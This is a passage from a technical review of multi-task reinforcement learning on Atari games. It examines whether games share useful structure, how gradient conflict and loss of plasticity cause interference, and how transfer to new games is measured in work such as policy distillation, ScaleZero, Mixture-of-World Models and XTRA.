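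Training would not produce exactly this network, but it could produce something similar, because the merged problem does not reward reusing structure across games. An agent without a task index needs some way to recognise which game it is playing.

The size of the network limits how completely it can separate the games. A layer that connects 570 neurons to 570 others has 324,900 weights. If each of the 57 games had its own ten neurons on each side, each game would use 100 weights, and all the games together would use 5,700. The other 98% of the weights would connect neurons that belong to different games. Training can usually raise scores by using those weights, so a strict division of neurons is unlikely in a network the size of a single expert. A strict division is much easier in a network many times that size.

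The recogniser would also make tests for sharing misleading. Removing a neuron from the *Pong* part hurts only *Pong*, but removing one from the recogniser could hurt all 57 games. By Sharma and colleagues' measure, the recogniser neuron would look like one of the most widely shared in the network, though it only helps keep the games separate. Csordás and colleagues suspect something similar in their own results, where a mechanism that chooses between addition and multiplication could explain the sharing in the first and last layers.

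Now suppose that the 57 parts share their first layer and nothing else. In DQN this layer has 32 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels in four frames, which makes 8,192 weights. Keeping one copy instead of 57 saves about 459,000 weights, or 0.5% of the total, so the claim about fewer weights is now true, but only just. The layer trains on the frames of every game, so the agent might also learn faster at first, if all the games need the same detectors for edges and movement. A researcher looking for shared weights would find them in every game, although everything the agent has learned about how to play is still separate.

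An agent can also share a lot of structure among only a few games. *Minari* (2026), a collection of recorded play, describes the 57 games as ranging from shooters such as *Space Invaders* to maze games, sports and games that are hard to explore. Suppose ten of them are shooters similar enough that one part of the network can learn a strategy for all ten: line up with a target, fire, and dodge return fire. The network then has 48 parts instead of 57, which saves 16% of the weights. A new shooter could start from the shared part, but a new maze game would gain nothing from it.

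These two networks could have the same average score. If the shared strategy raised scores by 30% in the ten shooters and changed nothing else, the mean expert-normalised score would rise by 5.3 points. A better first layer that raised every score by 5.3% would give the same mean.

### Do Atari games have structure to share?

In *ARROW*, the tasks "without shared structure" are *Ms. Pacman*, *Boxing*, *Crazy Climber*, *Frostbite*, *Seaquest* and *Enduro*. The tasks with shared structure are six versions of CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The versions differ in their backgrounds and graphics, and in one of them the camera does not stay centred on the player.

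The Atari label is a judgement, not a measurement. The researchers picked the six games to be diverse, and a set that included *Space Invaders*, *Phoenix* and *Demon Attack* would have been harder to describe that way. The CoinRun versions, by contrast, are all the same game. The two sets are at opposite ends of a scale, and most selections from the 57 Atari games probably fall between them.

The results don't settle the matter either. *ARROW* measures forward transfer, which compares an agent's average score while it learns a task after others with its average when it learns that task alone. Zero means earlier tasks made no difference. According to *ARROW*, unrelated tasks should not produce positive transfer. On CoinRun, all three agents had positive transfer in both the standard and reversed task orders, with medians from 0.26 to 0.58. On Atari, DreamerV3 had a median of +0.61 in one order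 and −0.30 in the other.

A figure of +0.61 suggests that these games share something, but the evidence is weak. It comes from only five runs, the middle half of which ranged from 0.29 to 0.81. The study also scaled all scores by the single-task results of its own agent, not DreamerV3's. Part of the figure may therefore reflect games that DreamerV3 learns well with or without earlier training, and the researchers describe its *Frostbite* scores as unusually high.

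The console gives the games something in common. According to the programmer's guide reproduced by AtariAge (1993), the hardware draws a playfield of walls and other scenery, plus five movable objects: two players, two missiles and a ball. Each missile shares its player's colour setting. The hardware also detects when any two of the six (the playfield and the five objects) touch, which gives 15 possible collisions. Programmers found ways to draw more objects, but many games still consist of a few small shapes, one of them controlled by the joystick, moving over a mostly still background.

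The object lists of Delfosse and colleagues describe 44 games in one format that gives each object a category, position, size and colour. The format leaves out things that matter in some games. For example, it treats the maze in *Ms. Pacman* as background, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that agents may have trouble learning the maze from object positions alone.

A common description is still not a common way to play. If an object moves at a steady speed, its next position follows from the last two:

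$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1}$$

A network could use this rule for both the ball in *Breakout* and the bombs in *Space Invaders*, but the player has to meet the ball and avoid the bombs. The hardware detects collisions the same way in both games, and each game's program determines whether a collision is good or bad for the player.

Hessel and colleagues call Atari's dynamics inconsistent, which fits the *Breakout* example, and contrast them with DeepMind Lab, where the world always behaves the same way. Atari games seem more alike in how things look and move than in what the player should do, so sharing is more plausible in the layers that process the image than in those that choose the action.

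Researchers can't adjust how much *Pong* has in common with *Seaquest*, but they can build tasks whose similarity they control. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid world in which an agent combines objects to make a goal object. The rules for combining objects never change. The researchers vary the map, the objects or the order of the steps, one at a time, and then switch the agent to tasks it has not seen. The more varied the first tasks were, the less the agent's success rate fell after the switch. In a second environment, where the agent pushes objects around, its success rate fell by about 0.95 after training on one recipe and by about 0.5 after training on 1,000. The agent trained on one recipe had learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere, although the tasks had plenty in common.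 In Atari, the nearest equivalent is a set of variants of one game.

### A control for each claim

Each of the four claims needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| One network can hold all the games | Experts with the same method, tuning and frames per game | The agent matches the experts in each game, not only on average |
| It needs fewer weights | Experts whose sizes add up to the agent's | The agent beats these smaller experts |
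| The games help each other | An expert as large as the whole agent, with the same frames of that game; also agents with unrelated partner games | The agent beats the expert, and gains more from related partners than from unrelated ones |
| New games come faster | An untrained network of the same design, on held-out games | The trained network reaches a given score in fewer frames |

The right size for the single-game experts depends on the claim being tested. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, the multi-task agent is about half the size of the 26 experts combined. To test whether sharing saves weights, each expert should be about half its current size, so that together they match the agent. If these smaller experts played as well as the originals, the saving would show only that the originals were larger than necessary. To test whether learning some games helps the agent play others, each expert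 should be as large as the whole agent. Otherwise, the agent might score higher just because its network is larger.

Pu and colleagues use their single-game networks as the baseline for judging "net positive knowledge transfer" and also call them an upper bound. The networks can't be both, since an agent that gained from joint training could score above them. A net gain of zero across games could mean that the games had no effect on each other, or that large gains in some games cancelled large losses in others, so scores have to be compared game by game.

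Training alongside unrelated games is the control that separates the effect of shared structure from the general effects of more varied data. Suppose an agent scores 100 in *Phoenix* after training on that game alone, 130 after adding five other shooters, and 120 after adding five games of other kinds instead, with the same number of *Phoenix* frames each time. Adding the shooters raised the score by 30 points, but only 10 of those depend on the added games being shooters. The other 20 could come from a better first layer, or from varied images that keep the network from overfitting to one game.

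Tests on new games need a similar control. A trained network may beat an untrained one on a held-out game only because it has learned to process Atari images, which it could have learned from a single game. Comparing it with a network trained on one game for the same total number of frames would show whether the variety of games made a difference. The choice of held-out game also matters. An agent trained on *Demon Attack* and *Space Invaders* may learn *Phoenix* quickly because all three are similar shooters. Holding out all the shooters is a harder test, and a gain there would be much stronger evidence that the agent had learned something general about Atari games.

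## What joint training shows about sharing and interference

The oldest direct evidence on whether one network can learn several Atari games together comes from *Policy Distillation* (2015). Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues trained one DQN network on *Freeway*, *Pong* and *Q-bert* at the same time, and trained a second network of the same design to imitate three expert networks, each already trained on one of the games. The imitator played better than the experts, while the network that learned the games directly played worse.

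### Holding games and learning them

Both networks had about 1.9 million weights, compared with 1.7 million for a single expert. The three games shared about 90% of the weights, and each had its own small output section, which the task index selected.

The imitator, or student, learned from screens recorded while the experts played. For each screen, the expert's action values $q_a$ became target probabilities:

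$$p(a) = \frac{e^{q_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q_b/\tau}}$$

Rusu and colleagues set τ to 0.01 because action values in Atari are often nearly equal. At that setting, an action whose value is 0.05 higher than another's gets 148 times the probability. The student therefore learns which action the expert prefers without having to reproduce the values.

The table gives scores as a percentage of the experts' scores, in tests that start from positions reached in human play. The last column gives the scores of students that each learned a single game.

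| Game | Joint DQN | One student for three games | One student per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 90.3% | 102.0% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 74.1% | 104.4% | 100.9% |
| Q-bert | 86.9% | 150.1% | 155.0% |
| Geometric mean | 83.5% | 116.9% | 117.4% |

Imitation raised the scores, and putting three games in one network made almost no difference. In *Q-bert*, the student that learned only that game gained just as much as the student that learned all three.

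The student plays all three games at least as well as the experts, so a network with 1.9 million weights is large enough to play them all well. Joint DQN scored worse with a network of the same size, so its shortfall came from learning. Rusu and colleagues blame interference between the games, differences in reward scale and the instability of learning values. Distillation removes all of these problems at once. Its targets are probabilities, which have the same scale in every game, and they stay fixed because the expert has finished learning. The student also sees good play from the start instead of having to discover it. The experiment therefore doesn't show which difference mattered most, though PopArt's later success suggests that scale was a large part of it.

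A network may also need more capacity to learn a game than to represent the final policy. Rusu and colleagues point out that a DQN network has to represent a series of policies before it reaches the last one. They found that a student network with 7% of an expert's weights could match the expert, whereas earlier work had found that small DQN networks trained from scratch do much worse.

Rusu and colleagues also trained one student on ten games. It had 6.8 million weights, four times as many as an expert, and reached a geometric mean of 89.3% of the experts' scores. Its results ranged from 155% in *Seaquest* to 32% in *Space Invaders*, and without *Space Invaders* the geometric mean would be 100%. In preliminary runs on ten games, joint DQN scored no better than chance on most of them, so the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

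The ten-game student is often taken as a demonstration of compression, since it replaces ten networks with one. Students that learned one game each compressed the same ten games much further:

| Networks | Weights in total | Score relative to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten experts | 16.9 million | 100% |
| Ten students, a quarter of the expert's size | 4.3 million | 108.3% |
| Ten students, 7% of the expert's size | 1.1 million | 101.7% |
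| Ten students, 4% of the expert's size | 0.6 million | 83.9% |
| One student for all ten games | 6.8 million | 89.3% |

Ten separate networks with a sixth of the shared student's weights in total outscored it. The shared student had also learned from more play, about 3,400 hours per game against 500. These figures don't prove that sharing wastes weights, because a smaller shared network might have done equally well. But they do show that a multi-task agent can be smaller than its experts combined without sharing any weights, because the experts are much larger than they need to be.

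### Gradient conflict

Interference has at least two distinct mechanisms. One acts on each update. The gradient $g_i$ of game *i* is the list of changes to the weights that would raise the game's loss fastest, and an update moves the weights the opposite way. The cosine between two games' gradients measures how far they agree:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\sum_w g_{i,w}\,g_{j,w}}{\sqrt{\sum_w g_{i,w}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w g_{j,w}^2}}$$

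The sums run over every weight *w* in the network, and the two square roots are the lengths of the gradients, $\|g_i\|$ and $\|g_j\|$.

A cosine of 1 means that the two games' gradients point in the same direction. At 0, a small update for one game does not affect the other. Below 0, the gradients conflict, and a small update for one game makes the agent worse at the other.

In joint training the network follows the sum of the gradients, so conflict does not always do harm. With two games, a small step still improves game *j* as long as

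$$\|g_j\| > -c_{ij}\,\|g_i\|$$

Suppose the cosine between two games' gradients is −0.3. If the gradients are equally long, both games still improve, but more slowly than each would alone. If the gradient of game *j* is a tenth as long as the other, every step makes game *j* worse. Unequal reward scales therefore turn a mild conflict between gradients into a serious one. PopArt mostly changes the gradients' lengths, not their directions, so it can keep one game's gradient from dominating another's but cannot remove the conflict.

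A positive cosine indicates positive transfer during training, meaning that practice at one game helps with the other. A method that moves every cosine to zero would therefore remove this help along with the interference.

### Loss of plasticity

The other mechanism is gradual. During long training, a network can lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning from new data. In a multi-task agent, the games that are quick to learn shape the network first. If the network has lost plasticity by the time it needs new features for a harder game, the agent stops improving in that game, and removing the other games from training would not restore its ability to learn.

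Researchers look for three symptoms. Pu and colleagues count a neuron as dormant when its output stays within 0.025 of zero. A dormant neuron contributes almost nothing and usually receives almost no gradient, so it tends to stay that way. They also track the length of the latent state, the list of numbers into which the network encodes each screen, because a growing length often accompanies unstable training. The last symptom is a fall in effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary:

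$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of direction *k* in the total variation, calculated from the layer's singular values. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.2, although the layer still has four directions.

### Why the shared UniZero agent collapsed

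ScaleZero, the agent from *One Model for All Tasks*, began as an attempt to fix a single-game method called UniZero. UniZero uses a world model built from a Transformer, a type of network that processes sequences. Before each action, it uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate 50 continuations inside the model. The policy then learns to imitate the search's output. To train UniZero on several games, Pu and colleagues added the games' losses together.

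One shared UniZero agent was trained on *Alien*, *Boxing*, *Chopper Command*, *Hero*, *Ms. Pacman*, *Pong*, *Road Runner* and *Seaquest*. It learned *Pong* quickly and kept playing it well, and its performance on *Hero* was also stable. Its scores on *Seaquest* and *Chopper Command* rose, then collapsed late in training. At about the same time, the share of dormant neurons in the Transformer jumped, the norm of the latent state grew much larger and the effective rank dropped.

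Differences in reward size are probably not the main cause, because UniZero already predicts rewards and values as probabilities over bins, which limits the size of the error signals.

Pu and colleagues instead propose a chain of causes. Gradients from the easier games dominate, and conflicting gradients partly cancel out, so the total update shrinks. The network's features then narrow to a few directions that suit no game in particular, and many neurons go dormant. The normalisation layers amplify the few remaining features, which increases the norm of the latent state.

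The evidence for this chain is mostly that the symptoms appear together, so the order of cause and effect could be different. When an agent starts to play *Seaquest* badly, its episodes get shorter and it sees less of the game, so worse play could be a cause of the narrower features as well as a result. Changing the network and watching both the scores and the symptoms is a stronger test.

### Five changes to the network

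Pu and colleagues tried five changes to UniZero on the same eight games.

| Change | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task label | Adds a learned list of numbers for each game to the network's input | Faster start on easy games, little lasting effect on hard ones |
| Image encoder | Replaces a convolutional network with a Vision Transformer | Hardly any difference |
| Latent normalisation | Replaces LayerNorm with SimNorm, which limits the length of the latent state | Prevented the collapse but seemed to restrict what the network could represent |
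| Mixture of experts | Replaces part of each Transformer block with nine modules, of which each input uses two | The largest and most consistent gain |
| Gradient correction | Reweights the games' gradients to reduce conflict | Gains in some games, at a high computing cost |

SimNorm splits the latent state's 768 numbers into 96 groups of eight and turns each group into probabilities that sum to 1. This keeps the norm of the whole vector between about 3.5 and 9.8, so it can't grow out of control. SimNorm stopped the collapse without adding capacity, so a lack of capacity was not the only cause. Pu and colleagues still chose LayerNorm for the final design, because the modules kept the latent state stable without such a strict limit.

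Adding the task label to the input probably had little effect because each game had its own output layers, so the label already determined which outputs the network used. Pu and colleagues conclude that a simple label cannot resolve conflicts deeper in the network. They also suspect that the learned labels become more similar during training, which would make it harder for the network to tell the games apart.

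Pu and colleagues also tested pretrained visual features by replacing the encoder with DINOv2, a network trained on ordinary images, and keeping its weights frozen. This did not consistently improve performance, which they attributed to how little Atari screens resemble photographs.

### How the modules reduce conflict

A mixture of experts is a layer made of parallel modules, called experts, and a small gate that selects which of them process each input. These experts are parts of one network, not single-task experts. Each block of ScaleZero has eight specialised modules and one shared module. Every input goes through the shared module and one specialised module.

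Pu and colleagues measured conflict as the worst disagreement between any two of the eight games. Conflict was lower in the modular layer, and at its input, than with the ordinary layer it replaced. At the output of the image encoder, which all the games share, conflict was about the same in both designs. Within the modular layer, the shared module had by far the most conflict, and the specialised modules had almost none. As training went on, each game used fewer modules.

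Part of this reduction follows from how the measure works. *Pong*'s gradient is zero in any module it doesn't use, so when *Pong* and *Seaquest* use different modules, their gradients in that part of the network have a cosine of zero, regardless of what the agent must learn for either game. The modules reduce conflict by reducing how much of the network the games share, so they also prevent training on one game from helping with the other there.

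The study also has a theoretical argument. Let *G* be the largest conflict possible within one module. If game *i* has settled on *a* modules, game *j* on *b* modules, and *U* of these are the same, then the expected conflict is at most about

$$G \cdot \frac{U}{ab}$$

Two games that use two modules each and have one in common get a limit of *G*/4, and games with none in common get a limit near zero. This describes late training, after the gate has learned to separate the games. Early on, when games choose modules more or less at random, the limit for a layer with *M* modules and *K* games is

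$$G \cdot \left(1 - \frac{M!}{(M-K)!\,M^K}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the chance that at least two games choose the same module. It is 99.8% with eight games and eight modules, and 100% with the 26 games of Atari 100k, so this limit gives almost no protection early in training. Any given pair of games has only a one in eight chance of sharing a module. But with 26 games and eight modules, some games must share even if the gate works perfectly, and the benefit depends on whether it puts compatible games together.

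In the 26-game version, the extra modules also give each block of the modular Transformer about nine times as many stored weights as a plain block, although the network uses only a fraction of them for any one input. The better scores could therefore come from separating the games, from having more weights, or from both. Pu and colleagues argue that enlarging a plain shared network makes the problem worse. Training a plain network with as many stored weights as ScaleZero would test that argument directly.

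### ScaleZero on 26 games

On Atari 100k, ScaleZero roughly matched 26 separate UniZero networks on mean score (39% against 38%) but trailed them on median. The shared version of UniZero did much worse than either. ScaleZero therefore improved joint training a lot, but mostly just to the level separate training had already reached.

Pu and colleagues present the comparison for each game as learning curves, without a table of final scores. They report that joint training brought a particularly clear gain in *Seaquest* but did badly in *Private Eye*. They attribute the gains to general knowledge, such as how objects move, that the network learns in simple games and applies in harder ones.

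The higher mean is weak evidence for this. A gap of one percentage point in the mean over 26 games is a total of 26 percentage points, and an agent could gain that many by scoring about three more points in *Boxing*, where the human and random scores are close.

*Seaquest* is more interesting because the shared UniZero collapsed there. But ScaleZero has 366 million weights and four Transformer blocks, while each separate UniZero network has 44 million weights and two blocks. A single-game agent with ScaleZero's design and size might also improve in *Seaquest*. Until someone tests one, ScaleZero's gain could be due to practice on the other 25 games or to its larger network.

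In the 2026 version of the study, the costs are clearer:

| | Stored weights | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleZero, 26 games | 366 million | about 6 days on 8 processors |
| Shared UniZero, 26 games | 160 million | about 5 days on 8 processors |
| Separate UniZero networks, 26 games | 1,139 million | 7 hours per game on 1 processor |

ScaleZero stores about a third as many weights as the separate networks combined, but with the same number of steps per game, it takes about 48 processor-days to train, while the separate networks take fewer than eight in total.

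Not all of that third of the weights is shared between games. Output layers that each serve a single game take up 81 million, and most of the Transformer's weights are in the specialised modules. Pu and colleagues also plotted 8,000 latent states on a two-dimensional map, where the states of each game formed a separate group. The ten-game student's activations had formed similar groups in 2015. We would expect such groups from a network that identifies the game and then processes it separately, but states can form separate groups and still pass through the same useful weights.

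### What *Mixture-of-World Models* shares

*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) starts from STORM, another single-game method with a Transformer world model. STORM failed to learn when it was given a task label and trained on all the games. With several image encoders, it still performed worse than the paper's own design. Its predictions remained poor, and it mixed up the games in its imagined play. The main problem was therefore in the part that predicts the games' behaviour, not only in the image encoder.

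Their agent divides the network more finely, so the amount of sharing differs from part to part.

| Part | Copies | Games that use each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | all 26 |
| Final Transformer | 1 | all 26 |
| Transformer modules | 12 | about 6.5 on average |
| Image encoder and decoder | 12 | about 2 on average |
| Predictors of the next state, the reward and the end of the game | 12 | the same groups as the encoders |
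| Critic | 12 | the same groups as the encoders |
| Task label | 26 | 1 |

A learned router picks three of the 12 Transformer modules for each game using only the game's task label, so at any point in training, all of that game's input goes through the same three. ScaleZero's gate instead picks a module for each piece of input. The researchers argue that choosing per input would split up the course of a game, leaving each module with only fragments to learn from.

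The label has a much larger role here than in the UniZero experiment, where it was one more input to weights that every game used. Here it determines which weights a game uses. The network also has to predict the label from its internal state, and scores dropped when the researchers removed this task.

The encoders, predictors and critics go to groups of games with similar gradients:

1. The agent collects play in every game by acting at random.
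2. One encoder and one set of predictors train on this fixed data for about 5,000 updates.
3. The researchers compute a gradient for each game and average it within each layer of the network, which makes it much shorter.
4. A clustering method sorts the games into 12 groups by these shortened gradients.
5. Each group gets its own copy of the trained parts, and the groups stay fixed from then on.

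At this point the agent hasn't learned to play anything, so the groups reflect how the games look and behave under random play. Two games that look alike but need opposite tactics could end up together. All the games share one policy regardless of grouping, and the policy is where opposite tactics matter most. Grouping by gradient still did better than assigning games to 12 groups at random, so even these early gradients help identify which games can share an encoder.

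The adjustable weight on each game's loss deals with size instead of direction. For each game the learner minimises

$$\frac{L_k}{\sigma_k} + \ln(1 + \sigma_k)$$

where $L_k$ is the game's loss and $\sigma_k$ is a scale that it learns along the way. At the best value of $\sigma_k$, an average loss of 100 shrinks to 0.99 and a loss of 0.1 becomes 0.27, so a thousandfold difference falls to less than fourfold.

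The researchers then removed or reduced parts of the design. Cutting the Transformer modules from 12 to 3 clearly lowered the scores, and using fewer encoders lowered them by less. Removing the final Transformer, which every game shares, caused a modest drop, while removing the specialised modules caused a much larger one. The researchers' explanation is that the Atari 100k games "share relatively little inter-task structure". This fits the other results, in which the agent depended most on the parts that kept groups of games apart.

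### Gains and losses by game

The single agent in *Mixture-of-World Models* nearly matches the mean score of 26 separate STORM networks (110.4% against 114.2%) with half the storage. Reruns of STORM often scored very differently from the original, so the table compares the agent with both. The last two columns show the agent's improvement over random play as a percentage of the separate network's improvement.

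| Game | Multi-task | STORM, rerun | STORM, original | Against rerun | Against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 859 | 366 | 1,316 | 264% | 63% |
| Battle Zone | 9,460 | 5,830 | 13,540 | 205% | 64% |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,492 | 1,490 | 2,673 | 185% | 92% |
| Kung Fu Master | 26,598 | 20,046 | 26,182 | 133% | 102% |
| Seaquest | 431 | 557 | 525 | 74% | 79% |
| Kangaroo | 2,014 | 3,512 | 4,208 | 57% | 47% |
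| Bank Heist | 517 | 990 | 641 | 52% | 80% |
| Breakout | 14 | 41 | 16 | 31% | 86% |

The three largest gains are all in games where the STORM rerun scored far below the original, and all three become losses when compared with the original scores. These gains seem to come more from weak runs of the separate networks than from transfer. *Kung Fu Master* shows a small gain against both sets of scores. *Kangaroo* shows a large loss against both, which makes it the best candidate in the table for real interference. The result for *Breakout* depends heavily on which STORM run is used for comparison.

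Joint training also does worse than separate training on *Seaquest* by both measures here, although Pu and colleagues report one of their clearest gains on that game. If training on other Atari games were generally useful for *Seaquest*, both agents would probably benefit. The two agents differ in many ways, so this does not refute transfer in ScaleZero, but it suggests that the gain depends on the method and not just on the games.

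### Parity and transfer

On average, both agents perform close to the level of separate networks, and the more cautious reading is that they have brought interference under control. The plain shared versions of UniZero and STORM show how severe interference can be without countermeasures, so matching separate networks is a real achievement even if no game helped another.

Matching the single-game experts also supports a claim of compression, but only in the sense that the joint model stores fewer weights. *Mixture-of-World Models* saves half the storage and ScaleZero about two thirds of the weights. Rusu and colleagues cut single-game DQN networks to a fifteenth of their size without losing performance, so these savings could come entirely from experts that are larger than necessary. World models may be harder to shrink because they have to predict screens as well as choose actions, so the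 joint models still need to be compared with smaller experts.

The more ambitious interpretation is that some games taught the network things that helped in others. The evidence is gains in particular games, but a larger network or more varied training data could also explain those gains. Each game in a shared agent can use a much larger network than it would have in a separate agent, about 13 times the size by storage in *Mixture-of-World Models* and eight times by weights in ScaleZero. Training on all 26 games could also produce a better image encoder, which would count as help from the other games, but of a much more modest kind than learning how to play.

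Gradient conflict measurements could distinguish these explanations better than the scores do. Pu and colleagues report the most negative cosine between any two games' gradients, which identifies the worst interference but doesn't measure cooperation. The most positive cosines would show which pairs of games were helping each other, and in which layers. If strongly positive cosines were common in the image encoder but rare in the layers that choose actions, the network would be sharing visual features across games but little of how to play them.

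## What training on many games does for a new game

If an agent has learned something general from many Atari games, it should learn its next game faster than a network trained from scratch. Researchers have tested this since 2015. Some found no gain, while others report that their agent outperformed another that had 16 times as much data on the new task.

### Equal frames and a fair start

In the transfer test, a network first trains on a set of games (pretraining), then continues from those weights on a game it has never seen (fine-tuning). A control network starts from random weights (from scratch) and trains on the new game for the same number of frames. The transfer ratio is calculated like the expert-normalised score, but with the scratch network's score in place of the expert's, so a ratio of 1.5 means a 50% gain over training from scratch.

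A comparison at equal frames counts only frames of the new game. It leaves out the pretraining on old games, which usually takes many more frames. Suppose an agent pretrains for 1 million steps on each of eight games, and then needs 50,000 steps to learn a new game instead of 100,000. It would have to learn 160 new games before the steps it saved equaled the 8 million steps of pretraining. The pretraining steps matter less if recordings of the old games already exist, and much of the work since 2022 has pretrained on recordings.

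The size of the control network matters too. Large networks often learn badly from a small amount of play, so a large pretrained network can beat the same network trained from scratch and still do no better than a small network trained from scratch.

### New games from recordings

*Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) was one of the first attempts at transfer to new games. It trained one student network to imitate experts for several games, much as in policy distillation, and then used the network's weights as the starting point for new games. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the early transfer studies, including this one, as limited to about a dozen games that tend to be similar.

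Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) worked on a larger scale in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, training one network on recordings of DQN agents playing about 40 games. The network, a decision transformer, receives the recent screens and actions together with a desired return, and predicts the action that would lead to that return. The researchers held out *Alien*, *Ms. Pacman*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Star Gunner*, then fine-tuned the network on 1% of a DQN agent's recorded play in each.

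Kumar and colleagues used the same held-out games and the same 1% of recordings, about 500,000 steps per game. Their method, scaled Q-learning, learns action values from recordings. A network may badly overrate actions that nobody took, because the recordings don't show what would have followed them. The method therefore adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions missing from the recordings. It also learns values by classification and gives each of the 40 training games its own output layer.

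Learning values works better than imitation when the recorded play is poor. In one experiment, the recordings covered only the first fifth of each DQN agent's training, and the play in them had an IQM of 51% of human level. Scaled Q-learning reached 77.8% on the 40 games, while the decision transformer reached 30.6%. When the recordings covered all of training, the two scored almost the same, at 114.1% and 111.8%.

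For the held-out games, Kumar and colleagues kept only the image encoder, replaced the later layers with new random ones, and trained the network on the small recordings. On average, the pretrained agent scored 45% higher than the same network trained from scratch and 82% higher than the other methods, which included the decision transformer.

The agent in this test used a ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, and had about 80 million weights in total. That is a lot of weights to train from scratch on 500,000 steps, so the 45% may partly reflect a weak control. A small network trained from scratch on the same recordings would be a stricter comparison.

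### Near and far games

The *Atari Pre-training Benchmark* (Atari-PB) tests how far the benefit of training on many games extends to new ones. In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) pretrained an encoder on recordings from 50 games, with 200,000 steps from each. They then tested it on ten "near" games, such as *Assault* and *Pong*, which are new but belong to familiar genres, and on five "far" games with unfamiliar tasks: *Basic Math*, *Human Cannonball*, *Klax* (a colour-matching game), *Othello* and *Surround*.

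After pretraining, they froze the encoder and trained new later layers on each game, both by imitating 50,000 recorded steps of expert play and, separately, by playing live for 50,000 steps. The table gives results for three kinds of pretraining and for an encoder with random weights. A score of 1 matches a fully trained DQN in the known and near games, but a Rainbow agent trained for 2 million steps in the far games, so near and far scores are on different scales.

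| What the encoder learned to predict | Known games, imitation | Near games, imitation | Far games, imitation | Near games, live | Far games, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Which frame comes soon after another | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| The player's recorded action | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Action values, from rewards | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

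Kim and colleagues conclude that general features, such as how objects look and move, help in all games, while knowledge of actions and rewards helps mainly in similar ones. The imitation results fit this conclusion. Learning from rewards gives the best encoder for known games, learning from actions for near games, and learning from the order of frames for far games. The live results fit less well, because the reward-trained encoder does best on the near games and the three pretrained encoders perform almost equally on the far ones.

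The far scores also usually depend on only three of the five games, *Basic Math*, *Human Cannonball* and *Surround*. In *Othello*, even the random encoder scores above the Rainbow agent, and in *Klax* every encoder scores close to zero. With three runs of each of the five games, the IQM drops the three highest and three lowest of the 15 scores, which will usually be the *Othello* and *Klax* runs.

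A frozen random encoder is also a much weaker control than a network trained on the game from scratch. Against that stronger control, Kim and colleagues found that encoders pretrained on the order of frames did slightly better. In live play, a three-layer network often outperformed a ResNet-50 when both were trained from scratch, so the choice of from-scratch network also matters.

### New games in live play

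Live play is a harder test, because the agent has to find the rewards itself. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) trained one Rainbow agent on up to ten games, then gave it 100,000 live steps in each of five new ones: *Assault*, *Battle Zone*, *Beam Rider*, *Ms. Pacman* and *Pong*. Networks trained from scratch were competitive with the pretrained agent on all five, over ten runs per game.

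Mandi and colleagues also tried Reptile, a method that looks for starting weights from which a few updates are enough to learn a new task. Reptile did better than training from scratch in *Assault* but worse in *Ms. Pacman* and *Beam Rider*. Transferring only the image layers gave almost the same result as transferring everything. They suggest that Atari games may differ too much, in both visuals and how they are played, for pretraining to help.

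Their experiment was unlikely to show much transfer, however. Pretraining lasted 1 million steps in total, or about 100,000 per game with ten games. After so few steps, an agent has barely started to learn most games, so it has little to transfer. The pretrained agent also chose from 18 actions in every game, including any that did nothing, while the agents trained from scratch had only the actions that work in their game. Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that ten games may be too few, and they aimed to compare pretraining with more complicated methods, not to show that it beats starting from scratch.

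Xu, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear gain with the same allowance of 100,000 live steps. Their method, XTRA, builds on EfficientZero, a single-game agent that plans with a learned model of the game. It works as follows:

1. EfficientZero agents play each old game, which yields about 1 million recorded steps per game.
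2. A separate teacher network learns each game from its recordings.
3. One student network learns to reproduce the teachers' outputs for all the games.
4. The student plays the new game and trains on that play, while it also continues to train on the old recordings.

The method uses teachers because a single network trained directly on the recordings of four games scored poorly in all of them. The student came close to the single-game networks in three of the four.

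The continued practice in step 4 keeps the early, clumsy play in the new game from erasing what the network has learned. Some old games could get in the way, so each one has a weight that depends on how well its gradient agrees with that of the new game:

$$\eta_i = \frac{\text{updates in which the cosine with old game } i \text{ exceeds } 0.1}{\text{updates checked}}$$

If the gradients agree in 30 of 100 updates, the old game gets a weight of 0.3. XTRA recomputes the weights at intervals, because the cosines change slowly and checking every update would take a lot of computation.

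### Where the 23% comes from

Xu and colleagues tested XTRA on five shooters and five maze games. For each game, they pretrained the agent on the other four of its type. XTRA's mean score was 23% higher than that of EfficientZero trained from scratch (36% higher on shooters and 11% higher on mazes). It scored lower than EfficientZero on two maze games, *Amidar* and *Wizard of Wor*.

The table shows each score divided by standard EfficientZero's score, averaged over the games. XTRA uses a larger image encoder than EfficientZero, so the table also includes the larger network trained from scratch.

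| Version | Shooters | Mazes | All ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, from scratch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Larger network, from scratch | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Larger network, pretrained, then the new game only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
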